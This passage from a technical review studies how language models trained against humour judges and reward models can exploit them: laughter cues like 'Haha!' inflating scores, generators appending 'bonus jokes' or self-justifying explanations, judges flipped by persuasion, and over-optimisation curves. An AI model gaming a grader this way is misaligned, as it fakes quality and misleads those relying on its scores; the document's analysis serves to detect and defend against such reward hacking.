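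Dividing the shift of 6.36 by 18.4 converts it into units of $T$. A generator that added "Haha!" to every reply would raise $T$ by about 0.35, ignoring the few cases where $L$ starts below −18.4. That is about 38 times the 0.0092 gain from Larson's final training run. Adding the word to only one reply in ten would still produce nearly four times that gain. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the 0.0092 comes from a later version of the scorer that removes laughter from the text before scoring it. "Haha!" would have added almost nothing to the score in that run.

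Among the neutral controls, "Okay." changed $L$ by −0.04 nats and "Hmm." by +0.16, so an extra word alone has little effect. "Nice!" added 1.19 nats, or about 0.065 units of $T$, which is still seven times the gain from training. Ending a reply with "Nice!" makes it friendlier but hardly funnier, so the score probably reflects a pleasant mood as well as amusement.

Larson's fix deletes laughter from the copy of the conversation that the audience model reads and leaves the replies unchanged. He tested it with 14 laughter-like endings. Before the fix, eight of them, including "lol", "heh" and "Haha!", added between 5.3 and 7.5 nats; afterwards they added between −0.01 and 0.06. The gain from the stage direction "laughs" between asterisks fell from 7.15 to 0.01 nats, but the gain from the same word in round brackets fell only from 7.11 to 2.06. Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" were missing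 from the deletion list and still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats, so a generator could have replaced "Haha!" with one of them for nearly as large a gain.

#### The partner's laughter

Larson's first fix deleted laughter only from the generator's replies. But the audience model plays the colleague, and a colleague who has just laughed is more likely to laugh again. To measure this effect, Larson scored each of 1,000 turns with and without the colleague's earlier laughter.

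On the 416 turns that followed a laugh, the laughter had added 0.102 to $T$, with an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.12. This is about eleven times the gain from the final training run. The other 584 turns had no laughter to delete, so they act as a control, showing a difference of 0.002 between two scores of the same text.

During training, a dull reply that happened to follow a laugh would therefore get credit for the laugh. A generator might also learn to make the colleague laugh early in the conversation by any means that worked. Larson found only a weak correlation, −0.135, between how often the generator and the colleague laughed, but he did not establish whether other behaviour by the generator could make the colleague laugh. His revised scorer deletes laughter from every speaker's text.

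#### Shuffled words

Before settling on the audience model, Larson tried to measure understandable surprise with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings lie close together. A language model predicted an ordinary next reply and then one with a twist. The actual reply passed only if it was far from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with the twist.

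Shuffling the words of a reply should make it fail, but this measure passed 13 of 50 shuffled replies and only 12 of 50 witty ones. Samples of 50 are too small to rule out a slight preference for wit, but a useful judge would have shown a clear one. Embeddings of this kind probably depend more on which words a text contains than on their order, which would explain the result.

Larson then added a fluency check, which measures how improbable the text is under a chat model. It perfectly separated shuffled replies from real ones on this set. But good jokes can also be improbable, and when he combined the check with a later version of the surprise measure, the combination rejected some witty replies too. It also failed his broader validation tests, and he did not use it for training. These last results come from his project log, because he did not recalculate them for the preprint.

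Fixes for other judges have also had side effects. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five chat reward models preferred correct answers to incorrect ones in school mathematics. The correct answers were about 170 words long in one version and padded to about 480 in the other. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. After a fix, a developer should therefore test edits in both directions and rerun the earlier probes.

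#### Whether the generator found the cues

Larson devised all these attacks himself, and his logs contain no sign that the generator used the four endings his fix had missed. In about 150,000 of its replies, the most common of the four appeared at most 15 times per 16,000 replies, and the others at most twice. A generator that had learned to exploit one of them would have used it far more often.

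Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the generator writes, so such rare endings had few chances to earn a reward. Larson's runs were also short, at 200 updates each. A longer run, or a generator that initially used more emoji, might have given a different result.

### Stress tests of other judges

Most recent stress tests are of judges that assess chat, essays or safety. These tests are more useful for choosing edits to try on a humour judge than for predicting how it will respond to them.

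Dev and colleagues tested judges including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four datasets. The judges were less stable when they graded student essays from 1 to 6 than when they answered yes-or-no questions about safety. On the essays, and on one of the two safety datasets that were given the same tests, they did worst when only the spacing changed, such as blank lines or indentation.

These results are preliminary because each essay test used only ten samples. The lowest figure for paraphrased essays was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40%, or four of ten paraphrases given the expected grade, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The judges' errors on the essays were small, averaging between 0.23 and 0.48 points. Errors of that size may not matter in a benchmark, but in GRPO an extra blank line could account for the entire difference between scores in a group.

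A better edit for humour is to attach a reply to the wrong prompt, which keeps its wording and length but usually ruins the joke. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) includes a similar test based on Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. People consistently rated unrelated answers as not funny, while language models tended to give them high scores. For captions, a developer could score each one with its own cartoon and again with a random one. If the two scores are close, the judge's score depends mostly on the caption alone. Lange's judge might have this problem, since many of its worst errors favoured generic captions.

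A prompted judge may also change its verdict under pressure. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine frontier models acting as judges reversed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts in response to fixed objections. When another language model tried to persuade them, they reversed between 62% and 91%, and successful pressure nearly always made the verdicts less accurate overall. None of the 14 tasks involved humour. A judge in training usually scores an output once, with no further exchange, so the finding matters more for judges that read long conversations, where the generator has several turns to influence the verdict.

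#### Checking the shift against people

A large score shift is not necessarily an error, because people may like the edit too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore showed people the same pairs of chat answers they had given the judges. They tested five features, with 100 pairs for each, and three people voted on every pair.

The models preferred answers in list form 89.5% of the time, but this is a less serious flaw than the figure alone suggests, because people often preferred the lists too. The reward models disagreed with the majority vote on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for vague answers and answers full of jargon. Prompted language models chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people were evenly split.

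Larson's laughter probe has no such human comparison. Real amusement probably doesn't explain the whole effect of "Haha!", but a small human vote on the edited replies would show whether it does.

### Searching for cues automatically

In all these tests, somebody first had to suspect a particular cue. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model for that step. The model reads several responses to one prompt, sorted by the reward model's scores, and proposes features shared by the high-scoring ones. Other language models then add each feature to existing responses. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but are not favoured by a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It proposes variations on these and repeats the process over five rounds.

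The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model for chat. The search found that the model often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. The 17 features that reached the final test included triple spaces between words, which few people would think to test by hand, and the closing phrase "Hope this helps!"

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the rewriting had added the intended features. It succeeded for nearly every response when the feature was the triple spaces or the closing phrase, but for only 77% when it was long, multi-sentence bullet points. A small shift in the score is hard to interpret when the edit often fails to add the feature.

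To see what the search might miss, they planted biases of their own in a reward model, such as a bonus for responses that begin with "Sure". The language model could identify a planted bias even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the bonus. It did worse when almost all or almost none of the responses had the feature. Each condition had only ten trials, so the success rates are rough. A developer could run the same check on a humour judge, for example by adding a secret bonus for captions that mention a dog and seeing whether the search finds it.

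The second judge is a weak point of this method for humour, because the search will discard a cue as harmless if both judges wrongly favour it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human choices instead. It starts from 50 pairs for each reward model and keeps a proposed cue only if the model's preference differed from the human choice and edits in both directions confirm the cue's effect. This requires far fewer human votes than training a judge.

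### Offensive content as a cue

Some humour judges score offensive jokes higher. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models the set-ups of 10,000 jokes from Reddit. The set-ups contained no stereotypes, although the full jokes did. Each model wrote five punchlines per set-up, and a humour judge trained on Reddit votes picked the best.

Among the winning punchlines, the mean humour score rose about 7% with stereotyping, from 0.834 for jokes without stereotypes to 0.869 for those with subtle ones and 0.891 for those with strong ones. It rose by a similar amount with toxicity, from 0.844 for non-toxic jokes to 0.900 for severely toxic ones. A prompted language model also favoured toxic jokes, labelling 62% of non-toxic jokes "hilarious", compared with 91% of mildly toxic and 83% of severely toxic ones.

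This is weaker evidence than a probe, because offensive and inoffensive punchlines also differ in other ways. The mean scores cover only the winning punchline for each set-up, so they largely compare different set-ups, although Dogra and colleagues treat the comparison as matched because the models completed fixed set-ups several times. It was also unclear which jokes were toxic, since under the plain prompt one classifier labelled 71% of them toxic and a language model labelled 35%.

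A breakdown for one of the six models suggests that subject matter explains part of the effect. Jokes with gender stereotypes averaged 0.780, while jokes that mentioned none of the groups studied averaged 0.669. Jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it averaged 0.746, almost the same as jokes with religious stereotypes (0.747). Jokes with racial stereotypes had the lowest average, 0.612. A cleaner test would add an insult that contributes nothing to the joke and measure how much the score changes.

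People may share some of this preference. Dogra and colleagues also looked at satirical headlines that three language models had written and people had already rated as funny or not. Stereotypes appeared in 20.5% of GPT-4's funny headlines and 9.1% of its others, which implies counts of 8 of 39 and 5 of 55. Across all three models, the counts come to 25 of 117 and 21 of 158, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

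If people do laugh more at offensive jokes, a more accurate humour judge will not solve the problem, because the higher score is correct. A developer who doesn't want such jokes needs a separate measure of offensiveness.

### What a passed probe leaves open

A probe covers only the edits that a person or program thought to try. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. None of 95 candidate features was significant in the section on following precise instructions. *UNMASK* notes that this section may have no surface cues, or may have cues that the method cannot express. Wang and colleagues found biases in only 7 of their 20 topics, and they also doubt that they found every bias.

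A cue can also work in some contexts even when its mean shift is near zero. Suppose an ending raises the score by 5 nats in half of the conversations and lowers it by 5 in the other half. The mean shift is zero, but the generator reads the conversation before replying and can learn when to use the ending. Reporting the standard deviation of the shifts along with the mean would reveal the problem.

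Most probes start from text written before training, but the generator's replies may look quite different after several hundred updates. Even if one extra exclamation mark doesn't change a judge's score for an ordinary joke, ten might change its score for a joke with no punchline. Repeating the probes on outputs from later in training would catch some of these cases.

A judge can pass every probe and still be poor at choosing between two competent jokes. Larson's fluency check ranked every real reply above every shuffled one, but fluency is a weak guide to which real reply is funnier.

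## How score and quality part as optimisation increases

A judge that passes every probe still makes errors, and the damage they do depends on how hard the developer optimises. They have much more influence when the developer picks the best of 10,000 captions than when the developer picks the better of two. Researchers have to measure quality at many levels of optimisation to find where it stops improving, and human ratings are too slow and expensive for that.

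### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" judge, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT, scored pairs of responses from a generator, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a generator against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with both judges.

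This design defines true quality as the gold score, so measuring it only requires running a model. The prompts were general instructions rather than requests for jokes.

The proxy's score kept rising as optimisation increased, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Larger proxies raised that peak, and so did more training data beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Repeating the same data barely helped, with four passes giving 0.684, whereas a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

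Gao and colleagues tested generators of only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### The curve for best-of-n

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fitted the gold scores well when they used the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, as the measure of distance from the starting generator. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true quality is

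$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $b$ sets how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the judge. The slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$ and its height is $a^2/(4b)$.

The next step is to convert $d$ into a number of samples. Suppose no two outputs tie, and let $u$ be the share of the generator's outputs that score below the chosen one. For a single random sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is therefore

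$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many studies treat it as the exact value. The true divergence can be much lower for a generator that repeats itself. If it produces only two captions for a cartoon, each half the time, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer takes.

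With the invented constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Taking the bound as exact, the formulas give these values:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

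The peak is broad. Sixteen samples give 90% of the maximum gain, and reaching the maximum takes about nine times as many. A developer who doesn't know the constants therefore loses little by stopping early. The best $n$ is sensitive to the judge. If a better judge lowered $b$ from 0.25 to 0.20, the peak would move to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, though its height would rise only from 1.00 to 1.25.

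Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

### The curve for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The formula's slope is $a - b - b\ln d$, which is zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gain is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, because its slope becomes infinite there. In the experiments, $a$ was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, while $b$ fell as the proxy got larger.

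With the same invented constants, the peak would be at $d = e^3$, about 20, or roughly 400 nats. Each method has its own constants, so this doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is a hundred times safer than best-of-n. The peak is also hard to forecast. Lowering $b$ to 0.20 moves it to $d = e^4$, or nearly 3,000 nats, so a modest error in estimating $b$ puts the predicted stopping point off by a factor of seven.

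Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n only selects from what the generator already produces, whereas each training update builds on the last and also changes behaviour unrelated to the score. A KL limit of 10 nats therefore restricts the two methods very differently. Gao and colleagues found that the methods' results matched more closely when compared at equal proxy scores, and on that comparison reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in gold score.

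"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports experiments with a KL penalty. With a larger penalty the generator stopped moving sooner, but at any given distance from its starting point its gold score was about the same as without one, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The paper cautions that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

A developer can also stop periodically, collect new labels and train a new judge. If the constants stay the same and distances add up across rounds, splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final gain. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula but did not test it.

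### Why quality falls

Selecting outputs by a judge's score favours those the judge has overrated. If the judge's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, this makes the gain in quality smaller but cannot explain a fall in quality.

Quality falls only if the judge's errors get worse as optimisation proceeds, and rare outputs are a likely source of such errors. Suppose one caption in a thousand is broken text unlike anything in the judge's training data, and the judge scores it above everything else. The highest-scoring of 16 captions will be broken 1.6% of the time. With 148 samples the figure is 14%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. The judge's average accuracy on ordinary captions would hardly reveal the problem, because 999 captions in a thousand are unaffected.

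Features that were helpful within the training data can also mislead the judge outside it. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the judge may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. They attribute most of the fall in their gold scores to errors of this kind, outside the range of the proxy's data.

One of their examples is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are much noisier than the averages, so this example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

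Quality can fall even if the judge is unbiased at every level of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but for those within one standard deviation of the average it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping everything that scores above 1 gives an average quality of about 0.74. Raising the cut-off to 3.5 lowers the average to about 0.31, because most of the outputs above it are middling ones that got lucky. (At extreme cut-offs the average slowly climbs towards 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the middling outputs most likely to pass are those closest to 1.)

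### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Kwa and colleagues' main argument is that a KL penalty can fail completely when the judge's scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential decay. Formally, $e^{cx}P(r > x)$ grows without limit for every $c > 0$, where $r$ is the score of a random output from the starting generator.

Consider a generator that behaves normally except that, with a small probability $1/t$, it writes something that scores above $t$. This raises its average score by at least about one point, however large $t$ is. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

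$$\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{1/t}{P(r>t)} \;-\; \frac{1}{t}$$

If $P(r>t) = t^{-3}$, which is a heavy tail, gaining one point requires a KL divergence of 0.082 nats at $t = 100$ and only 0.013 nats at $t = 1{,}000$. The generator can therefore gain the point with almost no divergence by choosing ever rarer and more overrated outputs. If the tail is exponential, with $P(r>t) = e^{-t}$, the required divergence stays close to 1 nat at both values.

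The same construction works for any desired average score. A caption generator could write ordinary captions 999 times in a thousand and output a string with an extremely high score the other time. Its average score would be high and its KL divergence tiny, but its captions would be no funnier.

The argument holds only if the extreme scores come from the judge's errors rather than real quality, and if the average score is finite. A judge with a maximum score, such as Larson's, is safe from this particular failure. The theorem also establishes only that such generators exist, and training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together.

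They found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models for chat, which they tested on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a language model. The scores for the real responses looked roughly normal, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points.

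Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no ceiling. The gold scores in the 2022 experiments fell, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of quality, and that outputs the judge badly overrates also tend to be bad. The "sorry" captions that Lange's judge overrated fit that description.

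### The same bend in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate judge whose errors the generator could exploit. They trained models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same kind of pairs. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method and used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

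For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Loosely constrained models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the results do not settle the exact shape of the curve.

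The cause may differ from the one in reinforcement learning. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the paired outputs change relative to each other. Suppose one reader prefers caption A to caption B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated caption C. A generator that writes A and B half the time each has the lowest possible loss. So does one that almost always writes C, however bad C is, as long as A and B stay equally likely. In a small simulated problem, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved probability onto sequences that weren't in the training data.

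GPT-4 judged the outputs here in place of people, and it never supplied training labels. The result therefore complements the gold-judge experiments, where the proxy was trained on labels from the same model that later measured quality.

### Over-optimisation without training

Increasing n in best-of-n can make the chosen answers worse, even though the generator is unchanged. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where an answer key replaces the gold judge. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to choose among answers to school mathematics problems. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the chosen answers' scores kept rising. The fall is therefore not just a product of using one model to grade another. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall.

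Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, best-of-n output must eventually get worse as n grows, because a judge with a small average error can still make large errors on rare outputs. The size of the loss depends on how often the starting generator produces good answers. If excellent captions are very rare, a judge can score them very inaccurately with little effect on its average error.

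*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that, as optimisation increases, true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This would make the best n easy to find, but the theorem is too general as written. Suppose captions are good if their scores are between the 50th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. The chosen caption is then good 21% of the time with one sample, 26% with two, 12% with ten and 63% with a hundred, so quality rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the claim holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

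### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain is no more than

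$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part involving $K$ follows from a short argument. For any $t > 0$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and the value of $t$ that makes this smallest gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At 4 nats the limit is 2.8 standard deviations, and a perfect judge choosing the best of 148 samples would achieve about 2.6.

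Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, and with an ordinary judge it may lower quality. Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies increasing $K$ by only about 2.3 nats.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is uncertain. $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The trend also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

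These experiments tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train the generator. They increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, so they don't show whether ten more captions for one cartoon help as much as one caption for each of ten cartoons.

### Stories judged by a model of Reddit voters

Of these experiments, the one closest to humour uses short stories. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of stories that Reddit users had voted on. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its labels and used them to train generators through online DPO, in which the generator keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better story in each pair.

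Some judges answered with just A or B, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But when the researchers used the judges for training, the short-answer judges produced the better generator in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the gold judge. In five of those, the difference was larger than the estimated uncertainty. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the reasoning may not explain these results.

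Even among versions of a single judge, accuracy was a poor guide to which would train the better generator. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge saved partway through its training agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs, and the final version on 82.3%, but the earlier version trained the better generator. This is a problem for selecting a humour judge by pairwise accuracy, because the test pairs come from before the generator's training and the judge has to score what the generator writes later.

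Over-optimisation was clear in some runs. Raychev and colleagues measured quality with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. One generator trained with a reasoning judge climbed to 803 points and then dropped to 501, below the 542 points of a generator whose judge had received no special training. In other runs, quality was still rising when training ended. The weakest KL constraint tested gave the highest gold ratings, so a large divergence alone does not indicate over-optimisation.

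At the best point of one successful run, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so it does not penalise a generator for opening nearly every story the same way. A reader would notice after three or four stories, and would likewise notice if a caption generator kept reusing one reliable joke.

### What a stand-in human leaves out

The gold judge is also a model and makes errors. In the riddle example, the answer the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole. The gold judge gave it 0.55 and gave "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment counted the pothole definition as the better answer.

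If the proxy and the gold judge share an error, exploiting it raises both scores, so the result looks like an improvement. Shared errors are likely when the models have similar designs and one learned from the other. Gao and colleagues give this correlation as a reason their results might not transfer to real use. In the story experiments, all the judges and generators came from the same family of models. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model from that family compare outputs from the two kinds of training, it chose the output from short-answer training in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking. Quality as judged by human readers could therefore peak earlier than these curves suggest.

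None of these studies measured a curve for jokes, so they give no values of $a$ and $b$ for a humour judge. Changing the learning rate when training against such a judge varies the amount of optimisation but controls the distance only indirectly. A developer could measure the curve more directly with best-of-n and human raters. They could generate 1,000 captions for each of several hundred cartoons, let the judge choose the best of the first 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,000, and ask people to compare each choice with a random caption. With 400 independent comparisons at each level, the margin of error on the win rate would be about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large fall in the win rate but not a slight one.

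## Training language models against humour judges

The best-documented attempts to train a language model against a humour judge come from a blog post, a benchmark paper, a master's thesis and a preprint. At least one automatic score rose in each. None showed that people found the trained model funnier, and only Lange asked a group of people.

### Jokes rated by GPT-4.1

Larson cites a 2025 blog experiment in which Qwen3-8B, an open language model, wrote jokes and GPT-4.1 rated them. The experimenters used GRPO to train Qwen on the ratings. At first they only asked GPT-4.1 to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept producing well-known jokes.

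Training may not have caused the model to recite old jokes. Larson also cites a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting, who asked ChatGPT for jokes and found that over 90% of its 1,008 outputs repeated the same 25. They weren't training ChatGPT against a judge, so a language model can recite jokes without such training. A judge that sees one joke at a time is also unlikely to mark down an old joke, which may well be funny. The experimenters wanted new jokes, but they didn't ask GPT-4.1 to assess novelty.

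The next rubric was more detailed and also rewarded originality. Qwen's score rose, and it began writing absurd stories, often with a "bonus joke" at the end. GPT-4.1 rated these additions highly. It gave one joke with a tiny alien spaceship added 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. An appended joke provides another chance to earn a high rating, and the generator can add one to any joke.

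A third prompt asked GPT-4.1 to rate only how funny the joke was, while keeping originality in mind. The score rose again, reaching 9 out of 10, and one of the top jokes involved a timeshare in hell. The experimenters resumed training from an earlier checkpoint, but the winning joke was again absurd. Their prompt had not asked for absurdity, so Qwen probably learned it from GPT-4.1's ratings.

The only human check was the experimenters' reaction, and they didn't find the jokes funny. This is weak evidence, but the jokes scored so highly that the disagreement is hard to dismiss. Readers of the post also found that the wording of the judge's prompt mattered. One asked Claude to rate a joke and got 6 out of 10, then got 3 after telling Claude to expect good and bad jokes and to be completely honest. Another tried something similar and still got 7.

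In a follow-up, the experimenters asked for the least funny joke possible and rewarded low funniness. One generator produced mostly meaningless characters, followed by an explanation of why this was among the least funny jokes. The judge gave it full marks for being unfunny. That score seems fair, but the explanation was also an argument for a high grade, and the judge read it along with the joke. Chat models often explain their jokes unasked, so the generator may not have learned to do this from the training. A developer can avoid the problem by passing only the joke to the judge.

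### Reinforcement learning, DPO and best-of-n on captions

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using the New Yorker ratings to improve Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. Each version wrote ten captions for each of 91 cartoons kept out of training. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each set of ten with ten human captions from the middle of the contest's ranking. In a separate test, GPT-4o picked the funniest caption from each set and compared the two.

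| Version of the model | Group win rate | Best-caption win rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.8% | 12.6% | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned on human captions | 14.3% | 8.2% | 0.58 |
| Best-of-n | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 24.7% | 13.2% | 0.60 |
| DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% | 0.71 |

The diversity score is higher when the captions for a cartoon differ more in meaning, and human captions score about 0.75. For best-of-n, the untrained model wrote 50 captions and the reward model chose ten. Fine-tuning made the captions worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training captions, which came from the top 1,000 in each contest and are mostly not particularly funny.

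PPO and best-of-n used the same reward model, yet PPO gained nothing over the untrained model on the group comparison. Zhang and colleagues also tracked PPO during training:

| Training iteration | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward-model score | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.259 |
| Group win rate | 17% | 25% | 16% | 10% | 6% | 5% |

The win rate rises from 17% to 25% and then falls to 5%, which resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with a gold judge. Here GPT-4 Turbo takes the gold judge's place, and the table lists results by training iteration instead of KL divergence. With 91 cartoons, a win rate of 25% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the fall is much too large to be chance, but the initial rise could be.

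PPO needed a simpler prompt, which lowered the starting win rate from 25.8% to 17%. At its best, PPO roughly made up for that drop. Even this result may slightly overstate PPO's improvement, because Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of GPT comparison to choose their training settings and stopping points.

The researchers suspect that PPO moved the captions away from the kind of text on which the reward model was reliable. This could happen without the captions becoming gibberish, because a small change of wording can ruin a joke. Best-of-n avoids the problem because it leaves the generator unchanged. However, it made the captions more alike, which suggests that the reward model favoured a narrow range of them, and it did not improve the best caption in the group.

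DPO gave the largest improvement in the best caption, at about three standard errors. It learned from pairs of human captions, so it didn't need a reward model to score newly generated text. Since DPO didn't train on GPT-4o's preferences either, its gain is unlikely to come from exploiting that judge. But people rated only Claude's captions, which were not part of this comparison.

### Lange's reward for humour and surprise

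Lange trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, giving it a written description of each cartoon. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Part of the reward came from the caption judge and the rest from CoVO (context-based score for value and originality), a measure Franceschelli and Musolesi had developed in 2025 for poems and mathematics.

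CoVO tries to capture surprise and relevance. For a caption with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$ about cartoon $x$, its originality is

$$o = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big[\max_w \ln p(w \mid x, t_{<i}) - \ln p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\Big]$$

where $p$ is the probability under the fine-tuned baseline. A caption made entirely of the likeliest tokens has an originality of 0, and each improbable token raises it. To measure relevance, which CoVO calls value, the baseline receives the caption and has to predict the cartoon's description. The value $v$ is the average log-probability of the description's tokens, again compared with the likeliest token at each step. It is 0 at best and more negative when the caption gives less away about the cartoon. The full reward is

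$$r = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)(\lambda_v v + \lambda_o o)$$

where $s$ is the humour judge's score and the other letters are weights. Lange trained versions on humour alone, on CoVO alone, on each half of CoVO and on a mixture.

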